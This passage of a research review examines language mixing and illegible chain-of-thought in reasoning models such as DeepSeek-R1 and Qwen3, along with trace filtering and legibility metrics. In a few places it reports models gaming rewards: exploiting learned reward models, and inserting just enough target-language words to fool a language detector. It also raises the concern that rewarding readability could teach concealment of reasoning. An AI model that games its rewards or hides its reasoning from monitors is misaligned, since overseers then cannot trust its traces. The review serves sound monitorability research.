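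Many of the language switches look sensible. For example, the model wrote the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. The word is less ambiguous than either Chinese equivalent and takes one token instead of two. Other times, the model switched when it was stuck, and often it still failed to find the answer.

The 5.6-point drop is probably larger than the drop a language reward would cause. Blocking words during generation takes away a habit the model relied on throughout training, whereas a model trained with a language reward has thousands of steps to learn other ways to reason. This may be why DeepSeek saw no clear loss in mathematics.

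Li and colleagues also examined successive checkpoints of a small model during reinforcement learning. Language mixing increased as training progressed, and mixed attempts consistently did better than single-language attempts at the same problem. In that run, the reward for correct answers selected for mixing, so the increase was not just neutral drift.

How much a model loses by staying in one language depends heavily on the language. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave logic puzzles in six languages to models distilled from R1 and restricted the script in which they could reason. For English, French and Chinese, restricting the models to the native script left accuracy about the same. For Hindi, forcing them to reason in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% in relative terms, and Hindi's own script gave the worst results. A reward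 for reasoning in the user's language would therefore push these models towards the script in which they perform worst on Hindi problems.

Wang and colleagues found that R1 itself still mixed languages despite its language reward, and mixed them more on harder puzzles. The distilled students also mixed languages more than the models they started from. The team measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line of a trace is in the same language and rises as the languages become more evenly spread. Average entropy was 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.23 for the student built on it.

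They suspect that the distillation data was mostly in English and Chinese. If so, removing mixed traces would not have prevented the problem. A student can learn to reason in English and Chinese from traces that are each entirely in one of those languages, and then slip into them when it gets a question in Arabic.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) distinguishes kinds of language mixing in more than 80,000 reasoning traces. Correct answers correlated with accurate switching, a more even mix of languages, and reasoning mainly in English, while wrong answers correlated with dense switching. These correlations don't establish cause. Models mix languages more on harder problems, so some of the dense switching may result from difficulty rather than cause errors. Even so, a reward that counts foreign words treats a precise technical term the same as confused switching.

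### Mixed traces that pass as consistent

A reward that assigns one language to a whole response can miss a great deal of mixing. *AdaMame* (2026) shows that a trace can get a perfect consistency score of 1.0, based on its dominant language, while switching heavily. The paper instead combines the share of lines in the right language, $L$, with the share of words, $W$, in a harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2LW}{L+W}.$$

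If a detector labels nine of a trace's ten lines as French, but only 60% of the words are French, the dominant-language score is 1.0 and the combined score is 0.72.

A training method can do well on one measure of language consistency and badly on another. M-Thinker rewards traces for keeping to one language and for matching the reasoning of an English version. On the 1.5-billion-parameter student distilled from R1, Liu and colleagues found that 99.7% of traces were in the right language after M-Thinker training. *AdaMame* instead measures the proportion of traces that contain more than one language. On school mathematics, this rose from 56.7% before training to 70.2% after one round of M-Thinker and 82.0% after two. The two teams used different problems and languages, so the figures are not directly comparable.

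*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) offers an explanation for such results. After M-Thinker training, traces that were supposed to be in the target language often contained Chinese and English words, and a Thai example printed in the paper is close to gibberish. The paper suggests that the model relied on its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to match the English version, and inserted just enough of the target language to pass a coarse language detector.

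DeepSeek's word count would have penalised many of those foreign words. But it has its own loophole, because a model could raise its score by adding words in the target language. If the target is English, a 100-word trace with 20 foreign words scores 0.8, and adding 100 words of English padding raises the score to 0.9. DeepSeek does not report that this happened.

### Unreadable text in the right language

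Even a perfect count of foreign words would miss most other kinds of drift. The table applies DeepSeek's formula to four invented traces for the earlier problem about seven boxes of 12 pens. The calculation ignores numbers and assumes the counter treats any word in Latin letters as English.

| Trace | Language score | What is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens, 所以 selling five leaves 79." | 0.89 | One Chinese word, meaning "so" |
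| "Seven boxes illuminate 84 schedulers. Marinade five, leaving 79." | 1.0 | Nonsense |
| "Bx 7, ea 12, tot 84. Sld 5, rem 79." | 1.0 | Private abbreviations |
| "Seven boxes of 12 cost 84 pens. Refund five, leaving 79." | 1.0 | "Cost" and "refund" have shifted meanings |

The trace with the lowest score is arguably the easiest to follow. Similar problems occur in real models. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a report from the AI safety research programme SPAR, notes the odd use of "vantage", "marinade" and "watchers" in traces from OpenAI's o3. Sullivan and Koller's trace about the cost of grooming a dog would also get the maximum score.

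A language score also misses repetition. Liu and colleagues counted responses that contained a repeated run of 20 tokens or the same long line at least six times. On non-English AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B had a repetition rate of 3.8% after training for correctness alone. With the 0.1 language bonus, every trace was in the right language, but the repetition rate was 30.7%. The full R3S method, which also withholds the reward from repetitive responses, reduced the rate to 9.8%.

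The SPAR team looked for training conditions that make traces unreadable. They gave further reinforcement learning to two small students distilled from R1 and asked an AI judge, Grok 4 Fast, to rate how legible the traces were. A high sampling temperature had the strongest effect. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small added reward for unpredictable text, the 1.5-billion-parameter model inserted more and more strange tokens while its accuracy on school mathematics held steady or improved. At 1.3, or without the added reward, the team saw little or no strange text on those problems. In a longer run on a larger problem set, a temperature of 1.5 produced strange text without the added reward, and some nonsense remained when the team later sampled from the model at a temperature of 1.

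A likely reason is that a higher temperature makes unusual tokens more frequent, and training then reinforces those that appear in correct attempts. Some of these tokens were foreign words or fragments of code, but others were ordinary English words, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", that recurred across separate runs. DeepSeek and Mistral both used more moderate temperatures and report that higher ones led to incoherent text. To avoid this, DeepSeek lowered its temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the second round of reinforcement learning.

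The team also rewarded models for moving away from their original behavior, reversing the usual penalty. The models often solved the problem in clear prose and then added long strings of random or repeated characters. By contrast, *Magistral* reports dropping the penalty altogether, and its models still wrote mostly in the user's language. Removing the penalty puts much less pressure on a model to diverge than rewarding divergence does.

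Pressure to be brief did not produce useful shorthand. When the team gradually lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's length limit, it learned to answer in about 180 tokens and its traces stayed generally legible, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. With a fixed budget of 50 tokens, it mostly stopped calculating and guessed.

In nearly all of the strange traces, the steps needed to solve the problem still appeared in plain language between the nonsense. The team therefore found no sign that the models had learned to reason in a code. These were small models under partly unrealistic pressures, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. The traces would still be poor distillation data, and a filter that checks only the final answer would keep them.

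Developers could reward readability directly by having an AI judge score each trace, but rewarding a model for how its trace reads may also teach it to conceal its reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it had found that models learn to exploit flaws in the reward model during long training runs. It did use one to score helpfulness on general requests, and in one experiment the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. Counting words in the target language is a crude measure of readability, but a model has fewer ways to exploit it.

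## Rejecting unreadable traces: the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 corpora

Developers can also remove odd language after reinforcement learning, when they choose which of the model's traces to train on next. DeepSeek set rules for which traces could enter the corpus used to train R1 and the six distilled students. Alibaba's Qwen Team published a longer list in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

In both cases, the developers rejected whole traces instead of repairing them, so the remaining traces are the model's own text. They can still contain faults that the filter's rules don't cover.

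### How DeepSeek chose the traces

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reasoning traces came from Dev2, the checkpoint at the end of the first round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem and kept only the correct ones.

Until then, DeepSeek had used only problems that a fixed rule could grade, such as mathematics problems with a definite answer. For the corpus, it added problems that needed a more flexible check. For some of these, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the model's answer was correct. The instructions define a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion. They don't mention clarity or language, so a correct but muddled answer could pass.

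DeepSeek then applied three readability rules, removing traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. It lists the rules in a single sentence without defining any of them. For the general examples in the same corpus, it requested a similar style, with short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting such as markdown. The filter may therefore have selected for DeepSeek's preferred style as much as for reasoning a reader could follow.

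A programming example that DeepSeek prints from the corpus suggests that the code rule rejected only formatted code blocks. The task is to write a small Python class that stores words and their definitions. The trace contains several lines of Python as ordinary text between sentences, without code-block markers. Readers would arguably find these lines easier to follow in a block.

Some of the invented traces from the previous section would also pass this filter. "Bx 7, ea 12, tot 84. Sld 5, rem 79" has the right answer, uses one language, and contains no long paragraph or code block. The trace that used "cost" and "refund" in shifted senses would pass for the same reasons. DeepSeek's list of filtering criteria for this corpus also omits repetition, which it had checked for when making the cold-start set.

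### What the corpus contains

The finished corpus had 804,745 examples. DeepSeek gives the following breakdown.

| Domain | Examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The first four rows add up to about 627,000 examples, somewhat more than the 600,000 reasoning examples DeepSeek mentions in its text. The general row falls short of the stated 200,000 by a similar amount, probably because DeepSeek describes its software engineering examples as non-reasoning data but counts them under code in the table.

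Multiplying the number of examples by their average length gives about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics and code make up 75% of the examples but 92% of the tokens. If all tokens have equal weight in fine-tuning, the model mostly learns to imitate the style of the mathematics and code traces.

The general examples cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek took some of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data. For certain tasks, it prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write out some reasoning before the answer, which DeepSeek calls "artificial reasoning traces", and human annotators checked the outputs for accuracy. Dev2 did not generate these traces, so they could not pass on patterns from Dev2's output.

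The mathematics and general examples are both mainly in Chinese and English. This supports Wang and colleagues' suspicion about why the distilled students slip into those two languages. DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

DeepSeek reports that creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 GPU hours, or about $10,000, out of 147,000 hours and $294,000 for R1-Zero and R1 together. Even if a stricter filter had required twice as much sampling, the total would have risen by only about 3%, so computing cost probably did not limit how selective DeepSeek could be.

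### Why DeepSeek's restart matters

DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than Dev2 on the new corpus, for two to three epochs. It mentions this among its training settings without explaining the choice.

After the restart, the new model could pick up Dev2's habits only from the traces. If DeepSeek had continued from Dev2, its habits would also have carried over in the weights, and fine-tuning would have had to remove the bad habits.

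Suppose a share $d$ of Dev2's correct traces contain some odd habit, and the filter misses a share $m$ of those. If it keeps all the clean traces, the share of odd traces in the corpus is

$$\frac{dm}{dm+(1-d)}.$$

With $d=0.2$ and $m=0.1$, filtering 100 correct traces leaves 80 clean ones and two odd ones, so the habit appears in 2.4% of the corpus. A base model trained to imitate this corpus should show the habit about 2.4% of the time, unless it already had the habit. Dev2 would start at 20%, and how far it moved towards 2.4% would depend on the fine-tuning.

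The difference could be larger on prompts unlike those in the corpus. Fine-tuning Dev2 on clean Chinese and English traces might barely change how it reasons about a question in Arabic, while a model restarted from the base would not have learned Dev2's habits at all.

The restart protects much less against faults the filter does not test for. For such a fault, $m=1$, so it is as common in the corpus as it was in Dev2's correct traces. In the example, the restarted model would learn to show it about 20% of the time.

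DeepSeek's results show how much a model can learn from text alone. The restarted model, Dev3, scored slightly higher than Dev2 on AIME 2024, and its rating on Codeforces programming problems rose from 1,687 to 1,746. Its score on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems was almost unchanged, at 95.4% against Dev2's 95.9%, but its score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. Overall, Dev3 acquired almost all the skill that Dev2 had gained from reinforcement learning, with some help from the added data. If traces can pass on skill in contest mathematics, they can probably pass on odd phrasing too.

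Dev3 then went through a second, 1,700-step round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's remark that traces often mixed languages during training comes from its description of this round, so language mixing seems to have returned even after the restart and the filtering. DeepSeek again included the language reward.

### The students trained on the corpus

DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on the same corpus, again in two to three passes. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen models and two from Meta's Llama models. The number at the end of each distilled model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

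| Starting model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 | 1,481 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 | 1,691 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 | 1,205 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 | 1,633 |
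| R1, for comparison | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 | 2,029 |

Even the smallest student did much better on AIME 2024 than GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of the time, which scored 9.3%. DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on the corpus instead. These results give other developers good reason to train on a strong model's traces when they can get them, and any faults in those traces may spread to the new models.

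DeepSeek gives two accounts of which model generated the students' training text. In its appendix on distillation, it says it generated the 800,000 examples with R1. In its appendix on the data, it says the reasoning traces came from the checkpoint after the first round of reinforcement learning. The second account fits the order of events better, since R1 itself was trained on those examples.

If that account is right, R1 and its students learned from the same text, and only R1 then had further reinforcement learning. Any drift from that later round could not have reached the students, so a study of the readability of R1's own traces doesn't directly measure the text that the students learned from.

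DeepSeek reports only how often the students' answers were right, not how readable their traces were. Wang and colleagues found that the students mixed languages more than their starting models did, which shows that removing mixed-language traces from the corpus was not enough to prevent mixing.

### Qwen3's longer list of rules

Qwen3 is a family of eight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The Qwen Team filtered at an earlier stage than DeepSeek, on the cold-start data for the largest models. The traces came from QwQ-32B, an existing Qwen reasoning model.

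The Qwen3 team filtered the problems before collecting any traces. It removed those that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, identified as hard to verify, such as problems with several sub-questions. It also removed any problem that the older model could answer correctly without a reasoning trace, because easy problems might teach a model to guess. QwQ-32B then wrote several responses to each remaining problem. When QwQ-32B consistently failed on a problem, human annotators assessed the responses.

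The team applied six rules for problems that QwQ-32B solved at least once. The table lists them next to the closest rules that DeepSeek describes for the R1 corpus.

| The Qwen Team rejected responses that... | Closest rule for the R1 corpus |
|---|---|
| gave a wrong final answer | Same rule |
| contained substantial repetition | None stated |
| clearly guessed without adequate reasoning | None stated |
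| had a summary inconsistent with the reasoning | None stated |
| mixed languages inappropriately or shifted in style | No mixed languages |
| looked too similar to possible validation problems | Mathematics only from competitions before 2023, plus a check for overlapping text |

DeepSeek's rules against long paragraphs and code blocks have no counterpart on the Qwen Team's list.

The Qwen Team's rules on guesswork and summaries check a response's content as well as its readability. The earlier trace, "Seven boxes of 12 make 82 pens. After selling three, the shop has 79," would pass DeepSeek's checks because it is fluent and ends with the right number. If its summary reads "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 5 = 79," the Qwen Team's rule on summaries should reject the response because the summary disagrees with the reasoning.

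However, the rule compares two texts from the same model, so it can't establish that either is faithful. The two would match if the summary repeated the wrong steps, or if the model had copied 79 from a note in the prompt and then written a sound calculation in both. The rule on guesswork would catch this copying only if the trace looked like a guess.

The word "inappropriately" suggests that the team allowed some mixing of languages. This is sensible in principle, since Li and colleagues found cases where a single English term made a Chinese trace clearer. But the team doesn't say which switches it considered appropriate, what counted as a shift in style, or whether a program, a language model or people applied the six rules.

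The language rule probably removed some of QwQ-32B's responses. An earlier version, QwQ-32B-Preview, mixed languages on most of Li and colleagues' Chinese problems. The released version may have behaved differently, and the Qwen Team doesn't report how often it mixed languages.

### From QwQ-32B to the smallest Qwen3 models

The Qwen Team used only a selected part of the filtered data for the cold start. It preferred few examples and few training steps because it wanted to teach basic reasoning patterns without limiting what the model could learn later. DeepSeek's second fine-tuning, by contrast, used hundreds of thousands of traces to transfer as much skill as possible.

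The Qwen Team then applied reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems that the cold start had not used. The largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 training steps. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps, but the Qwen Team used large batches of unstated size, so the step counts are a poor guide to how much opportunity each model had to drift. The team mentions no reward for language or readability at this stage.

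The next stage taught the model to answer either with or without a reasoning trace. For the examples with reasoning, the team used the model to generate new traces for the cold-start problems, then applied rejection sampling. It used the model's own traces so that further fine-tuning would not damage performance. The team does not say whether it applied the six rules again.

Unlike DeepSeek, the Qwen Team continued training the model that had just been through reinforcement learning, so any drift could persist in the weights as well as in the new traces.

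Fine-tuning a model on its own traces has an unusual property. For a model $\pi$ and traces $o$ that it samples for a question $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\nabla\log\pi(o\mid q)\right]=0.$$

The expression in brackets is the direction in which training on one trace moves the weights. Its average over all the model's traces is zero, so when developers train on an unfiltered sample, the effects cancel out on average, at least at the start of training. Any systematic change comes from how the traces are selected. Suppose a tenth of the model's correct traces use a private shorthand. If the filter removes them, training makes the shorthand rarer. If the filter checks only the answer, and traces with shorthand are correct as often as the others, about a tenth of the training examples contain the shorthand, and it stays roughly as common as before.

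So this stage would have countered drift if the Qwen Team reused its rules on repetition, language and style, but if it checked only the answers, most of the drift that didn't affect accuracy would have remained.

The Qwen3 Technical Report gives scores after each stage for the 32-billion-parameter model. The new fine-tuning lowered the score on AIME 2024 from 83.8% to 81.9% and raised the score for following instructions from 73.0% to 78.4%. A final round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task raised the instruction score to 85.0%, while the AIME 2024 score fell to 81.4%. None of the benchmarks measures how readable the traces are.

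The Qwen team trained the six smaller Qwen3 models in two steps, using the larger models as teachers. It first trained them on text from the teachers, as DeepSeek had done with its students. It then used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own response and is trained to bring its probabilities for each possible next token closer to the teacher's.

A text filter can do much less in on-policy distillation, because the teacher never writes a finished trace that developers could reject. Suppose the student has written "Seven boxes of 12 make 84 pens," and the teacher gives a probability of 90% to "so" and 5% to its Chinese equivalent, "所以". A student trained on a filtered corpus would see only traces that continue in English, but here it learns to match the 5% as well. Conversely, if the student often switches to Chinese and the teacher almost never does, training corrects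 the student at the exact point where it would switch. The readability of the student's language therefore depends heavily on the teacher's token probabilities.

The Qwen Team had good practical reasons to use on-policy distillation. It compared the method with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning raised it to 67.6% in 17,920. The team doesn't compare the language of the resulting traces.

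The reasoning style passed from QwQ-32B to the large Qwen3 models, back into those models through their own traces, and then to the smaller models. The Qwen Team describes readability rules only for the first transfer.

### What the two companies disclose

Both companies describe their filters in words, but neither gives enough detail for anyone to reproduce them.

| | R1 corpus | Qwen3 cold-start data |
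|---|---|---|
| Rejection rules | Named | Named |
| Thresholds, such as how much mixing is too much | Not given | Not given |
| Responses sampled per problem | "Multiple" | *N*, with no value |
| Size of the final set | 804,745 examples | Not given |
| Share of traces rejected under each rule | Not given | Not given |
| Test of training with and without the filter | None reported | None reported |
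| Readability of the traces that remained | Not measured | Not measured |

The rejection rates would be especially useful. Suppose DeepSeek had 600,000 traces left after applying its readability rules. The published corpus would look the same whether the rules had rejected 5% of about 632,000 correct traces or half of 1.2 million, but Dev2's language would have been mostly acceptable by DeepSeek's standard in the first case and would have had serious readability problems in the second. Developers could also compare the rates across successive models, since a rising rate under unchanged rules would be an early sign of drift.

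DeepSeek could have tested the readability rules by fine-tuning two copies of the base model on equal numbers of correct traces for the same problems, applying the rules to only one set. It could then have compared the models' accuracy and the readability of their traces, before and after further reinforcement learning. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the filter improved the next model's language or whether the improvement came mostly from the language reward and the cold start.

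Experiments by other researchers show that selection can matter, but they tested different rules and don't isolate the effect of making traces easier to read. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that student models improved when the training data left out the R1 traces that most often branched into new approaches. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports that GLM-4.6, trained on its own attempts at long tasks, had an average score of 0.421 when the attempts were filtered for quality and 0.205 when they were not.

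Outside researchers could run some of the missing tests if they had the original data. DeepSeek says it has released its fine-tuning data, but *DeepSeek-R1* has only the placeholder "xxx" where the address should be. Even the full corpus would contain only the traces that passed the filters, so researchers could not calculate the rejection rates from it.

### Filtering rules in later reports

The later *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Qwen models that also process images, describes cleaning cold-start responses in line with the method used for Qwen3. About half of the problems came with images. The developers also discarded mathematics problems with images if a Qwen3 model could solve them without seeing the image. This stops a model from learning to ignore images, but it doesn't directly affect readability.

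*Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes length, structure and repetition filters for traces from gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. Each response needed both a reasoning trace and a final answer, and the researchers removed responses in which the teacher tried to call an outside tool. They found that the teacher tended to repeat paragraphs, sentences or phrases, particularly at lower temperatures, so lowering the temperature to avoid incoherent text can increase repetition.

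The clearest successor to DeepSeek's procedure is in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The developers trained a model with reinforcement learning, sampled its traces, and filtered them to about a million examples. They then went back to the clean pre-trained checkpoint, fine-tuned it on these examples, and began a second round of reinforcement learning from the result. They cite DeepSeek's work as the basis for this approach.

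Their filter also uses a language model as a critic, a test that DeepSeek does not describe. The critic scores each trace for logical coherence, lack of repetition, and whether the intermediate steps are based on what the image shows. The developers reject traces that score low or take shortcuts. Such a critic could reject "Seven boxes illuminate 84 schedulers", which would pass a check for mixed languages. But the scores depend on how well the critic reads the trace, and a model trained on similar traces may accept phrasing that would confuse a person.

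DeepSeek has moved away from a single filtered corpus. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialist models for different domains, with separate versions for different amounts of reasoning, and used length penalties during reinforcement learning to control how much each version wrote. The rest of the process largely follows DeepSeek-V3.2, with one major change: on-policy distillation replaces the stage that trained one model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks.

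This applies the Qwen Team's method for small models to the training of DeepSeek's main ones. Filters can still clean the text used in earlier stages, but in this stage the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. To keep odd language out, developers would need to check the teacher's outputs before distillation or measure the student's traces afterwards.

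## Testing readability with weaker models and AI judges

DeepSeek and the Qwen Team describe rules that mostly reject traces for visible faults, such as mixed languages or repetition. Researchers have also tested readability by asking an AI judge to score the trace, or by giving part of the trace to a weaker model to see whether that model can finish the problem. The three methods can give different results for the same trace.

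Suppose a model writes the following invented trace to solve the competition problem from the first section, in which $S_n$ is a whole number only for $n=12$. The trace includes some of the odd words found in o3's traces.

1. Vantage the sum as a path from the origin to (17, n²).
2. Marinade flat: S is √(n⁴ + 289).
3. Maybe calculus, watchers disclaim.
4. 289 is 17², so S − n² = 1 and S + n² = 289.
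5. So n² is 144 and n is 12.

The trace would pass the rules DeepSeek describes for the R1 corpus because its answer is right, every word is English, and it has no long paragraphs or code blocks.

### Scores from an AI judge

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides a prompt that any capable language model can use to score a trace. The model gives two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures how well a typical person could follow the trace unaided, in the language of the question. Coverage measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the answer. A complete solution in German to an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace loses no points for temporarily pursuing a wrong approach, provided a reader can follow it.

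A legibility score of 4 means the whole trace is understandable, 3 allows occasional difficult phrases, and 2 means some parts make no sense. The algebra in the invented trace is clear, but three of its five steps contain strange words, so it would probably get a 2 or 3 and be rejected by a filter that required a 4.

Emmons and colleagues tested their prompt on a chemistry trace that they had damaged by hand, and revised it until the scores matched their expectations. They then damaged a larger set of traces automatically, for example by encoding the text or replacing words with nonsense. Legibility scores fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. The judge can therefore detect these kinds of damage, but the team did not compare the judge's scores with ratings from a panel of readers.

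The team then had Gemini 2.5 Pro score correct traces from five models on difficult problems, and repeated the scoring with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives average legibility as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model that wrote the traces | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 99.6 |
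| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 93.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as the judge, gave no trace a score below 2. It mostly criticized circular or convoluted reasoning, and it also flagged R1's occasional switches to Chinese.

Emmons and colleagues consider the two judges' results similar, which is reasonable for comparing models, but the difference could matter more for a filter. Qwen3-235B's traces lost an average of 0.11 points out of 4 with the first judge and 0.26 with the second. If every imperfect trace lost exactly one point, a filter that required a 4 would reject about 11% of the traces with the first judge and 26% with the second.

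*CLORE* (2026) instead has three commercial models each estimate what percentage of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, and averages their estimates. This measures more directly how much of a long trace is affected. But a clear digression also counts as irrelevant, so a high percentage does not always mean that the trace is hard to read.

Emmons and colleagues advise against using their scores as a training objective, because a model may learn to score well with the judge without its output becoming easier to read. Filtering a corpus by these scores also optimizes for them, though less strongly, because the next model learns from the text that scored well.

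### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

Another approach treats a text as legible if a weaker reader can work with it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) studied whether human judges could assess solutions to school mathematics problems, and found a tension between a model's performance and the legibility of its solutions. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito apply a related idea to reasoning traces by measuring "transfer utility", or how much a partial trace helps a weaker model reach the right answer.

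The 84,396 traces came from 12 open models run on three datasets. MATH has 5,000 competition problems, GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, and LSAT has 1,598 logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The weaker models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion. Neither had been explicitly trained to write reasoning traces.

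For each correct trace, the team gave a weaker model the first three sentences and had it continue to an answer, then repeated this with the first six, the first nine, and so on to the end. Suppose a weaker model gets these results on the invented trace when shown one more step each time.

| Share of the trace shown | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model's answer | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

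First-order transfer utility is the average accuracy along this curve:

$$\text{FOTU}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu(x),$$

where $X$ is the set of points on the curve and $\mu(x)$ is the weaker model's accuracy after seeing $x$% of the trace. Here it is 3/5, or 60%. The actual study divides each trace into 50 intervals and averages over many traces and both weaker models.

The regression rate measures how often more text turns the weaker model's right answer into a wrong one. In the example, the remark about calculus causes this in one of four transitions, so the rate is 25%.

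Second-order transfer utility needs several traces. Let $h(x)$ be the share of traces for which the weaker model first succeeds at point $x$. Then

$$\text{SOTU}=\frac{-\sum_x h(x)\log h(x)}{\log |X|}.$$

If the first successes on four traces come at 20%, 40%, 40% and 80%, the result is about 0.65. If they all come at 40%, it is 0. Roytburg and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that useful information is spread evenly through the traces. But the formula measures variation between traces, so the value could also be high if each trace had all its useful information in one sentence and the position of that sentence varied from trace to trace.

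### How the 12 models compared

The paper's rankings do not fully agree, so the table below averages the raw values from the paper's appendix, weighting each dataset equally. It shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per trace | First-order transfer (%) | Second-order transfer (%) | Regression rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 1,462 | 43.0 | 77.8 | 9.6 |
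| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 4,312 | 61.2 | 71.7 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70 | 4,767 | 56.9 | 68.5 | 4.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68 | 3,099 | 43.3 | 74.5 | 10.9 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 960 | 41.8 | 85.6 | 9.7 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 58 | 5,716 | 60.3 | 64.6 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 696 | 44.0 | 90.0 | 10.7 |

No model did well on every measure. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate and wrote fairly short traces, but ranked 11th of the 12 models on first-order transfer. Kimi-K2-Thinking and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B led on first-order transfer but wrote much longer traces.

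DeepSeek-R1 came third on first-order transfer and had the lowest regression rate on all three datasets. Its distilled model came tenth, with a regression rate more than twice as high. This comparison cannot establish that the student lost some of its teacher's clarity, because the R1 in the study is a later version, R1-0528, while the student was trained on DeepSeek's original corpus. The two models also differ greatly in size.

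Roytburg and colleagues report a weak negative correlation of −0.35 between accuracy and first-order transfer, and conclude that current training produces traces that are effective for strong models but hard for weaker ones to use. The appendix values give less support for this, because the −0.35 pools all 36 combinations of model and dataset. Within each dataset, the correlation is about −0.25 for MATH, −0.13 for GPQA and −0.06 for LSAT. Part of the overall correlation comes from differences between the datasets, since models were most accurate on MATH, where transfer was lowest, and least accurate on GPQA, where it was highest. GPQA is multiple-choice, so a weaker model can sometimes guess the right answer, and the transfer measure does not subtract what that model could achieve without a trace.

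The accuracy figures may also be too low for some models. The distilled R1 model solved 79% of the MATH problems here, compared with 94.3% in DeepSeek's test on 500 of them. The limit of 8,192 tokens per response may have cut off some long attempts.

Length also complicates the transfer scores, because half of a 5,000-token trace gives a weaker model much more text than half of a 700-token one. Longer traces did tend to score higher (a correlation of 0.68), but when the team adjusted for length, the new ranking still correlated at 0.73 with the original. The team also checked whether traces scored well simply by stating the answer early, and found only a weak relationship. The rankings changed little when the team used other weaker models, including a third with 7 billion parameters.

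Transfer utility also helped predict how well a weaker model could check a trace for mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors in correct MATH traces and asked Phi-3-Mini to identify the wrong traces. Phi-3-Mini's overall score for detecting errors correlated at 0.85 with the first-order transfer utility of the model that wrote the traces. With Llama-3.2-1B as the checker, the correlation was −0.61, so the link depends on the checker's ability. On GPQA, no link remained after adjustment for length, probably because the weaker models lacked the scientific knowledge to check the traces.

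Reward models are trained to score the quality of responses. The scores of two such models had almost no correlation with the transfer utility of individual traces, so developers can't assume that a reward model alone will select for transfer utility.

### What each test would let into a corpus

The table applies the three tests to the invented trace. The thresholds for the judge and the weaker model are illustrative, since neither paper proposes a threshold for filtering a corpus.

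| Test | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's surface rules | No fault found | Keep |
| AI judge, requiring a legibility score of 4 | 2 or 3 | Reject |
| Weaker model, requiring at least 50% first-order transfer | 60% | Keep |

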